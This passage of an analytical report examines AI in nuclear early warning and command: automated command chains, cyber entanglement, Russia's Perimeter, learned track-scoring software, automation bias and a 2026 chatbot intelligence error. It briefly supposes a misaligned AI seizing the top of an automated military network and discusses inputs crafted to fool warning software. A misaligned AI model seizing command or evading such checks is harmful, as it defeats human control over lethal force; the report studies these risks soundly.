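| Containment | Limits how much of the force one compromised person or machine can control | No, because the president commands the whole force |
| Soundness of command | Checks the order itself, by requiring someone else's agreement or letting subordinates refuse an unlawful order | Possibly, if someone else doubted the alarm |

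Torges argues that commanders have good reason to invest in integrity and containment, because both protect their own control. They often resist soundness of command because it limits what they can do. Nuclear command fits this pattern. The historian Wellerstein (2020) observes that practically every nuclear-armed state gives a single leader the authority to order a nuclear strike. Someone trying to cause a launch would therefore do better to deceive that leader than to impersonate them.

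Torges writes mainly about ordinary armed forces. Officers and soldiers can question a strange order, delay it or refuse it, so one corrupt order does not automatically spread through an army. Machines that replaced them might carry out every order that appeared genuine. A hacker, a coup plotter or a misaligned AI that took over the top of such a network could then control most of the force.

Shared software would make this worse because one flaw could let an intruder past every check at once, as with the cross-check between sensors. A nuclear state that automated the steps between the president and the weapons would face the same problem, even if it kept a person at each end.

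Blocking an order is easier than forging one, because an intruder only has to stop a message from arriving. According to Acton, a state might discover such an attack only when it tried to launch its weapons and failed. But he considers a permanent "kill switch" fanciful and thinks an attacker would have a "pause button" at best. Nuclear-armed states probably have several communication systems, and with enough time they could find ways to send orders without electronics.

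Blocking a launch order would not itself launch a weapon, but governments might take dangerous precautions against it. Many nuclear weapons have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that prevent anyone from using them without a code. A government that feared hackers could jam the locks might remove them. It might also authorise officers in advance to launch if they lost contact with their leaders, and those officers could then mistake a broken communications link for an attack. Acton cites Cold War interviews by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, which found that officers tended to interpret lost contact this way. The United States no longer delegates launch authority, and communications blackouts have become much less likely. There is better evidence that officers can mistake a lost connection for an attack than that fear of AI would lead any government to loosen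 its controls.

### Attacks on systems that serve two purposes

The satellites that would warn the United States of a nuclear attack also detect conventional missiles and help American defences shoot them down. An enemy in a conventional war might therefore attack the satellites without planning to use nuclear weapons. *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (Acton, 2018) describes this problem as entanglement. Nuclear command systems are entangled if they also support conventional operations, if non-nuclear weapons can damage them, or both.

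In one of his examples, Russia fires conventional missiles at targets in Europe and American defences intercept them. Russia then attacks the American warning system to weaken those defences. Officials in Washington might conclude that Russia was clearing the way for a limited nuclear strike. If the United States hit Russia's or China's warning systems, that country might suspect that an attack on its nuclear forces would follow.

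Acton thinks the victim would be more likely to respond with nuclear threats or wider conventional attacks than with nuclear weapons. But those responses could frighten the other side. For example, China might send its mobile missiles out of their bases to protect them, and the United States might think China was preparing to fire them.

Hacking makes such mistakes easier. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) explains that a network's operator often cannot tell whether an intruder is spying or preparing an attack. Acton adds that malicious software might spread by accident from a conventional military network to a nuclear one, and that the victim might blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had hacked into its military networks. White House official Richard Clarke recalled that the government "assumed"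 Iraq was responsible, but the hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

AI could increase the number of these incidents. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* that attackers now use AI at every stage of an intrusion. An AI agent told to search an enemy's supply network might follow a connection into a network that also carries missile warnings. Even if its operators wanted only information, the victim would find an intruder in its nuclear command system in the middle of a war. AI might also help the victim analyse the intruder's software more quickly, but determining with certainty who sent it could still take longer than the crisis allowed.

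In May 2024, Ukraine appears to have attacked two Russian early-warning radars, severely damaging the one at Armavir, near the Black Sea. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, suggests that Ukraine may have wanted to stop that radar from detecting its conventional missiles. The other, at Orsk, was too far away to help Russia in the fighting. Russia's published doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command system, but it did not do so. According to Liang (2024), in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, the United States officially told Ukraine of its concerns.

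In 2026, Iran damaged a large AN/FPS-132 early-warning radar in Qatar on the first day of its war with the United States, as satellite images in TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* confirmed. This did not lead to nuclear use either. These cases show that countries at war will attack warning radars and the victim may tolerate it. But neither Ukraine nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so American officials had no reason to see the damage in Qatar as preparation for an Iranian nuclear strike. Russia had more reason to worry, since it might have suspected that Washington was behind the Ukrainian attacks. Restraint would be much harder in a war where one nuclear-armed power disabled another's early-warning system.

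Critics doubt the last step in Acton's argument, from a damaged command system to nuclear use. Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, reject the idea that a country would fire its weapons for fear of losing them, because launching would invite the retaliation it most wants to avoid. They also point out that countries have often used systems with both nuclear and conventional roles without causing a nuclear war. Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that far too much of the writing on the subject relies on unfounded hypotheses about what hackers can do and how leaders would respond.

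The critics are right that this step has the least evidence behind it. But a destroyed radar could also lead to war by making an ordinary false alarm harder to recognize. In the earlier invented example, a satellite alarm during a severe crisis had a 50% chance of being real until the radars confirmed or contradicted it. If an enemy had just destroyed the radar, the president would not have that check, and the attack on the radar would make a nuclear strike seem more likely.

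### Can AI find hidden weapons?

Nuclear-armed states protect their second-strike forces partly by hiding missiles on submarines and trucks. If AI made those missiles easier to find, these states might adopt launch on warning, or fire early in a crisis. A false alarm would then be more dangerous, even if AI did not cause it.

In the late 1980s, an American research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile missiles. Geist and Lohn (2018) describe the project in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a report on three workshops that RAND held in 2017, where nuclear specialists and AI researchers tried to look ahead to 2040.

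Geist and Lohn argued chiefly that AI would not have to work well to be dangerous. If Russia believed that the United States could track its missile trucks, it might feel pressure to launch the missiles before losing them. They thought a system that almost worked might be more dangerous than one that did, because it would leave both sides uncertain about what would happen in a war.

Finding a truck is also only part of the job, because it can keep moving while a missile is on its way. If it can drive in any direction, the area in which it might be grows with the square of the time since anyone last saw it:

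**search area = π × (speed × time)²**

At 30 kilometres an hour, a truck could be anywhere within about 80 square kilometres after ten minutes, and within about 700 after half an hour. Roads and forests would limit where it could go, but the attacker would still need to keep watching it or use several warheads. In RAND's model, covering one launcher took three large warheads or five smaller ones, fired from a submarine ten minutes away. One or two accurate cruise missiles might be enough if fired from much closer, but moving them into position could make the other side fear an attack and fire first.

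An attacker would also have to destroy nearly every weapon at once. This table assumes that a country has 100 hidden launchers and that the attacker's chance of destroying each one is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

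Even a 99% success rate would probably leave the attacker facing retaliation, although missile defences might stop some of the surviving weapons. The chances of finding each launcher may also not be independent. If all the launchers relied on the same camouflage and AI learned to see through it, the attacker might find nearly all of them.

AI can also help the side that is hiding. Geist and Lohn gave the name "Subversionists" to workshop participants who stressed how easily an enemy could mislead AI. Changes too small for a person to notice can make software misidentify what an image shows. Researchers have since used printed patterns to hide cars from software that searches aerial photographs. In his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist argues that AI could thicken the fog of war instead of clearing it. A country could use AI to plan convincing decoys and misleading signals, leaving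 its enemy unsure which detections to believe.

The hider has an advantage, because a few surviving weapons may be enough to deter an attack, whereas the attacker has to find almost all of them. But the owner could never be sure that the decoys still worked, because an enemy that had learned to recognise them would keep this secret. Deception could also encourage an attack. Geist and Lohn warned that a country might think it had found a way to fool its enemy's warning AI, and so expect to escape retaliation.

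The dispute remains open. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued since 2017 that better sensors and data processing are making hidden forces much easier to find. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* accepts that AI could help but stresses that a disarming strike would need the forces' locations in real time. AI has improved greatly since these works appeared, so doubts about whether software can recognise a missile truck in a photograph are now much less convincing. But better software cannot shorten a missile's flight or analyse places that no sensor covers.

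Submarines are harder to find than trucks because seawater blocks radar and most light. Hacking might reveal where a country's mobile missiles are if its commanders track them, but Acton notes that only the crew of an American missile submarine knows its location on patrol. The future capabilities listed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* include AI that could make the oceans transparent, so that submarines would be easier to find. No government has publicly shown that it can continuously track all of another country's missile submarines.

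Fear that the United States could find Russia's mobile missiles may already have influenced Russian policy. Geist and Lohn describe how Russia had planned to rely more on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones, but then began developing a new silo missile, Sarmat. The silos would probably not survive a first strike without extra defences, so Russia would be under pressure to launch the missiles while an attack was on its way. Fear for the mobile missiles seems to have contributed to the change, but the evidence is only suggestive, because Russia was also worried about American missile defences and a large missile has other attractions.

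A frightened country could build more submarines and decoys, or move its missiles more often, instead of planning to launch sooner. These measures might lead to an arms race, but they would not require anyone to decide within minutes whether to launch. The argument is therefore strongest for countries that cannot afford a larger hidden force, or that must respond to a new threat during a crisis. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* predicts that such countries will also be the most willing to accept risky automation.

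### Less time to decide

The Irregular Warfare Center says there is less time to verify an alert and make a deliberate decision than at any point since the Cold War, because of Russia's hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons. Hypersonic missiles and ordinary long-range ballistic missiles both travel at more than five times the speed of sound, but the new hypersonic glide weapons fly lower for much of the journey and can change course.

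Ground radar detects lower-flying objects later because of the Earth's curve. It could detect an object at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres from about 3,400 kilometres away, but an object at 50 kilometres from only about 800 kilometres away. If both travelled over the ground at six kilometres a second, a radar at the target would give about nine minutes' warning of the higher object and two minutes' warning of the lower one. Radars closer to the attacker would give more warning, and infrared satellites would still detect the launch.

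A glide weapon would mainly weaken radar's role as an independent check on satellite warnings. On Blair's timetable, radar confirmation already comes only two to seven minutes before the president's deadline. If it came several minutes later for a glide weapon, the president might have to decide on satellite evidence alone. Because the weapon can turn, officers might also not know which country it would hit. AI does not cause this problem, and software that tracked a manoeuvring weapon from space could reduce it.

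AI has more to do with the growing speed of conventional war. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven Smart System, a military platform made by Palantir, during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting might move faster than people could authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

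Faster targeting could compress weeks of strikes against a nuclear-armed enemy into one night. Some might hit warning radars or mobile nuclear missiles before diplomats could explain that the attacker had not meant to target them. The enemy's leader would then have to interpret many alarming events at once. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* warns that the need to fight at machine speed could increase the risk of unintended escalation in this way.

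But a fast conventional war does not force a leader to decide quickly whether to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* distinguishes launch on warning, which may leave only minutes to decide, from situations where leaders could deliberate for days or weeks. A leader with a secure second-strike force can usually wait, however quickly the enemy is choosing conventional targets. The war with Iran is evidence that militaries use AI in targeting, but it can't show how a nuclear-armed government would react to being targeted that way.

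AI could also give leaders more time by processing information faster. On Blair's timetable, American warning teams have about three minutes to assess the first satellite data. If software safely cut that to one minute, the president could have nine minutes from the briefing to the decision instead of seven, but only if the military didn't use the time saved to move the deadline earlier.

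## Where is AI already used in warning and command, and how can it fail there?

Computers have helped warn of nuclear attack since the late 1950s, when an American network called SAGE combined data from hundreds of radars to direct the defence against Soviet bombers. Militaries are now supplementing such rule-based programs with machine learning, which can find patterns that programmers didn't specify but makes mistakes that are harder to predict. Governments keep most of this work secret, so the lack of a public record is only weak evidence that a country isn't using machine learning in this way.

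### The United States

The best-documented case is a program that the defence company Northrop Grumman developed to separate false missile tracks from real ones. A track is a series of detections that seem to come from one moving object. The program uses data from the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), a group of American missile-warning satellites. Reim reports in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that there are about 1,200 false alarms for every real missile launch. Staff dismiss nearly all of them as routine.

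More sensitive satellite sensors produce more false tracks, John Stengel, a director at Northrop, told the defence news site C4ISRNET in January 2024. Northrop trained its program on an archive of real and false SBIRS tracks. The program checks features such as speed, shape and altitude, and flags tracks that don't look like missiles. It still shows those tracks to an operator, who decides. Reim puts the reduction in false tracks at 80%, but the figure on Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* page is 70%.

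The program was due to enter service in 2025, but there is no public confirmation that it did. That September, the military accepted an upgrade to FORGE, its new ground system for processing data from the warning satellites, according to U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone*. It is unclear whether Northrop's program is part of it.

Other American software combines data from many sources, a technique called sensor fusion. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a NORAD system that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Before Pathfinder, much of this data stayed in separate systems, so nobody at NORAD could see it all together.

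In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, published *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a notice inviting companies to propose new warning software. The software would combine radar and satellite data with live video and classified intelligence reports, then issue "confidence-scored alerts". It should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts could go to an analyst, to a person supervising an automated process, or directly to other machines.

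*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as help for missile defence crews, who must decide quickly which incoming objects to target with scarce interceptors. The notice doesn't mention nuclear command, but missile defence and nuclear warning share satellites, so software built for one could easily end up being used for the other. The two jobs call for different compromises between missing real threats and raising false alarms, because firing an interceptor at a false target wastes an expensive missile, whereas a false nuclear warning could start a war. The Space Force is also developing space-based interceptors to demonstrate by 2028, and its procurement arm, Space Systems Command, says AI must be part of the wider defence against fast, manoeuvring missiles.

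Strategic Command has said it will use AI within limits. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making" but remain subordinate to human authority. He promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*, his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told a conference that the first country to master AI responsibly for sensing, planning and command would have "a profound, possibly existential advantage". Correll also wanted to preserve human judgement.

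These limits still allow a good deal of AI. Even if a person must approve each step, software can select the information that person sees. In his statement, Cotton also looked for ways to "bridge the gap" towards using AI in the nuclear systems themselves. Six months later, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote for the Arms Control Association that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command. He may have meant the formal process of deciding and ordering a launch, because his claim is otherwise hard to reconcile with Cotton's.

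The Pentagon may be moving slowly on nuclear uses of AI. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that these uses are "clearly taking a back seat" there to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although the military is bringing AI into the cybersecurity of its nuclear command systems.

### Russia's Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand in the West, so that it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe it as semi-autonomous. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) draws on the recollections of Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system. In outline, it was meant to work like this:

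1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as shaking ground and radiation.
3. The system checks whether its links to the military leadership still work.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, a small crew in a deep bunker receives authority to launch.
5. If the crew decides to retaliate, command rockets fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

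Soviet designers considered a version of Perimeter with no crew, but the leadership rejected it. The system therefore automates the transfer of authority and leaves the final decision to people. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. There is no public evidence that Russia has since removed the crew or added machine learning.

A fake missile track alone would not meet Perimeter's conditions, which include explosions and lost contact. Yarynich believed Perimeter made accidental war less likely, because a leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. His argument is sound as long as the sensors and communication links work. If they failed together during a crisis, the crew would have to decide whether Moscow had been destroyed without being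 able to ask their superiors.

### China and the other nuclear-armed states

China's government said in a 2017 plan that it wanted all kinds of AI to become "quickly embedded" in defence innovation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) thought the United States, Russia and China would probably all explore nuclear uses of AI. In 2024 China and the United States agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, which rules out a machine deciding to launch but barely covers software in a warning centre. China's warning satellites are newer than America's, so it probably has less past data to train such software on.

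North Korea has gone furthest towards automatic retaliation in its public statements. Under a law of September 2022, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law doesn't mention AI, and it may only mean that officers have orders to fire if they lose their leader. No comparable programme is publicly documented in Britain, France, India, Pakistan or Israel. But Britain uses American satellite data, so an error in American software could affect it too.

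| Country | System | Publicly known status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Software that detects launches by fixed rules | In service for decades |
| United States | Pathfinder, which combines data from over 300 sensors | In service |
| United States | Northrop's program to reduce false missile tracks | Developed with archived data; due in 2025, but entry into service unconfirmed |
| United States | DIU's software to combine sensor data and intelligence | Planned; proposals were due in September 2026 |
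| Russia | Perimeter | In service; no public evidence of machine learning |
| China | Machine learning in nuclear warning | Plausible, but no confirmed system |
| North Korea | "Automatic" retaliation | Written into law; how it would work is unknown |

### The case for AI in warning

Existing warning systems have made serious mistakes without machine learning. Staff have to check thousands of possible missile events a month, at all hours, for signs of an attack. If there are 1,200 false tracks for each real launch, removing 80% of them would leave 240, and removing 70% would leave 360. Staff could then spend more time on each remaining doubtful track.

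Northrop's program still shows an operator the tracks it rejects, in case one is a real missile. The operator therefore saves time only by giving those tracks less attention than before, which increases the risk of missing a real missile as the time saved grows.

Agahi suggests two other uses. Software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of known missiles, which would help distinguish a missile from sunlight or a fire. It could also look for odd patterns in readings that suggest a broken sensor. The false alarms of June 1980 support the second use, because the missile counts jumped about in a way they wouldn't in a real attack. However, a short program with fixed rules might have caught that fault without machine learning.

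McDonnell and colleagues also list giving leaders more time and calming crises as possible benefits. Software that dismissed a false alarm in seconds could spare a president the emergency call. This may be the best argument for AI in warning, because leaders would have to make fewer decisions under pressure. But the software would have to be right about the hard cases, and the published percentages don't show how many of the removed tracks were hard.

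Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, wants to use AI for a different purpose. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, argues that planners should use it to study how an enemy might respond to an American attack, while people keep the decision. In his invented example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons, and a model of Chinese decision-making gives these forecasts:

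| Chinese response | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| No response | 20% |
| Nuclear attack on the US base in Guam | 10% |
| Nuclear attack on Hawaii | 2% |

Peters concludes that if AI can predict such things better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. But it is hard to test whether AI can. Ten similar crises would all pass without a nuclear attack on Guam about 35% of the time if the true risk were 10% in each, and about 82% of the time if it were 2%. Even ten crises would therefore leave the forecast largely untested, and there have been no close equivalents. The precise percentages are the least trustworthy part of a model's output, but a planner might still notice in its reasoning a possible response that the staff had overlooked.

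### Should a machine be able to retaliate?

In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed a more radical use of AI in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, an article in the magazine War on the Rocks. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were leaving American leaders too little time to detect an attack, decide and give orders, so an enemy might believe it could destroy the leadership before the president responded. They suggested an AI system that would detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces according to responses chosen in advance. An enemy could then gain nothing by striking quickly, and the president would have chosen the response calmly, long before any alarm. They have since repeated the proposal.

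Luke O'Brien replied in the same magazine that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, also rejected the idea within weeks, saying nuclear command was the one area where he would hold back from using AI.

The main objection is that an American system designed to beat a fast attack would presumably have to act on the warning, while the missiles were still in the air, whereas Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions. A convincing false attack would then lead straight to a launch, with nobody like Petrov in a position to doubt it. If the American system also waited for explosions, it would be much safer, but it would add little to the existing submarine force except a more reliable way to send the launch order, which the military can also pursue through tougher communications and a clear line of succession.

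Automation could also make nuclear threats more effective, which might tempt a government that doesn't fear a surprise attack. Schwartz and Horowitz start from the familiar problem that a threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. A leader who handed the decision to a machine would give up the chance to back down, so the threat might become more believable.

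They tested this in 2025 with survey experiments on British members of parliament and the British public. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia and threatened Britain and other NATO countries with nuclear attack if they helped Estonia. Participants found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when an automated system would carry it out.

An experiment of this kind can show how people respond when they are told the automation exists. A real government would have to convince its opponents that the machine existed, was switched on and could not be switched off. Russia would have an obvious reason to keep a secret off switch, so NATO would have reason to suspect one. Even so, the members of parliament are closer to real decision-makers than most survey participants, and their answers are a reason to take the temptation seriously. Dmitry Medvedev,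 Russia's former president, alluded to the Dead Hand during an online quarrel with Donald Trump in July 2025, and Trump announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

A machine built to carry out such a threat could be easier to set off by mistake than a missile warning system, because it would have to recognise whether NATO had "intervened". A missile leaves a hot plume and follows a predictable path, but soldiers near a border might be on an exercise, evacuating civilians or going to war. A forged report might be enough to make the machine misclassify what they were doing.

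### How learned warning software fails

Northrop's program and others like it learn by adjusting until their scores separate the real launches in the archive from the false tracks. They score each new track by how closely it resembles the real launches. Engineers choose the score above which a track counts as a probable missile. Raising that threshold removes more false alarms but makes the program more likely to dismiss a real missile.

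There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so the software has to learn from missile tests, space launches and conventional missiles in wars such as those in Ukraine and Iran. Tests usually involve one or a few missiles from known sites, while an attack might involve hundreds at once. Engineers can add simulated attacks, and DIU counts the ability to use synthetic data in a product's favour. But a simulation includes only what its designers think of, so it may leave out causes of false alarms like the radar echoes from the moon that the Thule radar's designers did not anticipate.

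Even for ordinary launches, testing has limits. If software recognises every launch in a test, a rule of thumb gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence:

**highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of launches in the test**

A system with a perfect score on 300 launches could therefore still miss one missile in a hundred. The rule also assumes that future launches will resemble the ones in the test, but in a war, enemy missiles might be new, smoke and fires might fill the satellites' view, and some radars might be gone. Stengel told C4ISRNET that Northrop would add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appeared. This works only for weapons that a country tests in view of the satellites before using them in an attack.

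Someone may also design an input to mislead the software. McDonnell and colleagues list adversary action and gaps in training data among the technical risks. The tricks that fool image-recognition software could also make a warning program mistake a harmless object for a missile, or a missile for a harmless object. An enemy planning a real attack may prefer the second error. Learned software doesn't make the sensors or their data easier to reach for a forger who wants to start a war, but it changes what the forgery has to fool. The software might give a high score to a signal that wouldn't fool an experienced officer, and the officer might see the score before examining the signal.

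A high confidence score from an AI warning system can be weak evidence of an attack. The score measures how closely an event resembles past examples, so it may be almost arbitrary for an event unlike any of them. Many programs can only label an event "missile" or "not a missile", and may give either label a high score even when the event is of a new kind. Older systems had a similar weakness, and gave very high confidence ratings to the false alarms of 1960 and 1983. Engineers can test whether events with a 90% score are real 90% of the time, and adjust the scores if they aren't, but only for kinds of event with enough past cases to check.

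Errors can also spread between programs. Shanahan worries most about AI outside the formal nuclear system, in intelligence analysis and conventional weapons, because leaders may not know that it has shaped what they are told. Suppose one program misreads a satellite image as showing a missile unit leaving its base. A language model puts this into an intelligence summary, and software like DIU's engine then combines the summary with the original satellite data, so one mistake looks like two pieces of evidence that agree. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. This would help expose such double counting if everyone along the chain kept a record.

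Discussing the American use of AI targeting in Iran, Agahi cites a strike on 28 February 2026 that hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. She uses it as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. Choosing targets is a different task from detecting missiles, but in both cases an AI's output can look reliable when the information behind it is poor.

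### One ambiguous track

Suppose a satellite detects a moving heat source, and the software gives it a 90% chance of being a missile. The figures in this example are invented, except for the 1,200 false tracks for each real launch.

The 90% may come from training on equal numbers of real and false tracks, which engineers often do when real examples are rare. Nine out of ten training tracks with this score were real, but the satellites detect far more false tracks than real launches. Suppose 9% of real launches and 1% of false tracks receive this score. Out of 1,000 real launches and 1,200,000 false tracks, the software would give the score to 90 real launches and 12,000 false tracks, so the chance that this one is real is about 0.7%.

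The radars could now check whether the track is real. Suppose they detect 99% of real missiles and, by coincidence, show a matching object for one false satellite track in 1,000. They would then match about 89 of the 90 real missiles and 12 of the false tracks, so a match would raise the chance that the track is real to 88%. If the radars were working and detected nothing, the chance would fall to about 1 in 13,000.

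Suppose the fusion software averages the scores from whatever sensors are available. It scores a radar match as 90% and an empty radar screen as 10%.

| What the radars report | Combined score on the screen | Chance that the track is a real missile |
|---|---|---|
| A matching object | 90% | 88% |
| No data, because the radar is out of action | 90% | 0.7% |
| Nothing, although the radar is working | 50% | Less than 0.01% |

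The screen shows 90% both when the radar has confirmed the missile and when the radar has been destroyed. When the two sensors disagree, it shows 50%, although the track is almost certainly false. An officer who saw each sensor's reading separately would notice the difference immediately.

Well-designed software would allow for how rare real launches are and give each sensor's report its proper weight, rather than average the scores like this. But the right allowance changes with events. If a war multiplied the number of real launches by a hundred, there would be only 12 false tracks for each real one, and the same satellite score of 90% would mean a 43% chance of a real missile before any radar report. Software set up for peacetime would then greatly underestimate the chance that a missile was real. Software set up for war would greatly overestimate it once the fighting stopped.

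A correct figure could also mislead. A real missile may be a test or, like the Norwegian rocket of 1995, part of a scientific experiment, so the chance of a missile is not the chance of an attack. If the software had already used intelligence about a crisis to raise its score, a president who then factored in the crisis would be counting the same evidence twice. Two tracks with a score of 50% can also call for different responses. Waiting for more data makes sense if both sensors have only a faint signal, but if one shows a clear attack and the other shows nothing, someone should call the radar station to find out why.

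In its notice, DIU asks for some of the information an officer would need, including "transparent reasoning" and a record of where the data came from. An officer could use these to trace a combined score back to a missing radar, but the score would appear on the screen within five seconds and tracing it would take longer.

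## Would the people in the chain catch a false alarm?

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, several people in the US military missed a chatbot's mistake before anyone noticed it. An intelligence report wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. The story became public in September, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), based on four anonymous sources.

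*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command, which runs the military's elite units, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

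CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, adds that nobody has explained how the officials discovered the error. This matters because a routine check would probably catch a similar mistake again, but one officer's hunch might not.

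CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no common rules for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators have asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general, the government's internal investigators, examine the case.

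One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is one person's opinion, and China might have responded to a boarding only with protests. The incident involved conventional forces, not missile warning, but it is relevant because of how the error spread. Everyone who read the report after the analyst saw a finished document in a familiar layout, without the chatbot's answer or the evidence behind it. Officers who could see only NORAD's combined display in 1979 were in a similar position. In both cases, people found the mistake by checking the original data. A cargo ship moves slowly enough for officials to do this while the boarding party prepares, but the people assessing a missile alarm would have only minutes.

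Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that long before AI, the military had bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment".

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and overlook what the system does not flag. Keating calls the ship incident a textbook example, and it may be, but a careless analyst could also have trusted a wrong note from a colleague. To show that the automation makes a difference, researchers need to compare people who do a task with a machine's help to people who do it without.

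Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment of this kind in 1999, using a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. These participants did worse at monitoring than those without the computer. They missed events that the computer failed to point out, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them. In a warning centre, the first error would be missing a real missile that the software had filtered out. The second would be believing a false track because the software had given it a high score, although the radar showed nothing.

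Chatbots seem to have similar effects. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton research in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that ordinary conversations with a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth, much as if they had seen only evidence that supported their existing view. An officer who already suspected an attack might therefore become surer after discussing it with a chatbot, without learning anything new.

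### A test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested a military task on a much larger scale in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, and asked each participant to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy.

After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten more rounds with some or all of the aircraft's distinguishing features hidden and only seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation and could change the answer. The recommendation came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the researchers described as either thoroughly tested or still in training. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation would be right or wrong.

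Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. The recommendations were right or wrong at random, so they should have contradicted the participant about half the time. If people rarely changed an answer that the recommendation supported, they must have given way in nearly half of the disagreements. They had no way of knowing that the advice was random, though, and many had good reason to doubt themselves, since the average practice score was 2.65 out of five and guessing would give 2.5.

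How often people followed the AI depended on what they knew about AI and how good they were at the task:

| Participants | How often they changed their answer after AI advice |
|---|---|
| Least background in AI | 20% |
| Moderate background in AI | 25% |
| Most background in AI | 16% |
| No practice answers correct | Over 25% |
| All five practice answers correct | 18% |

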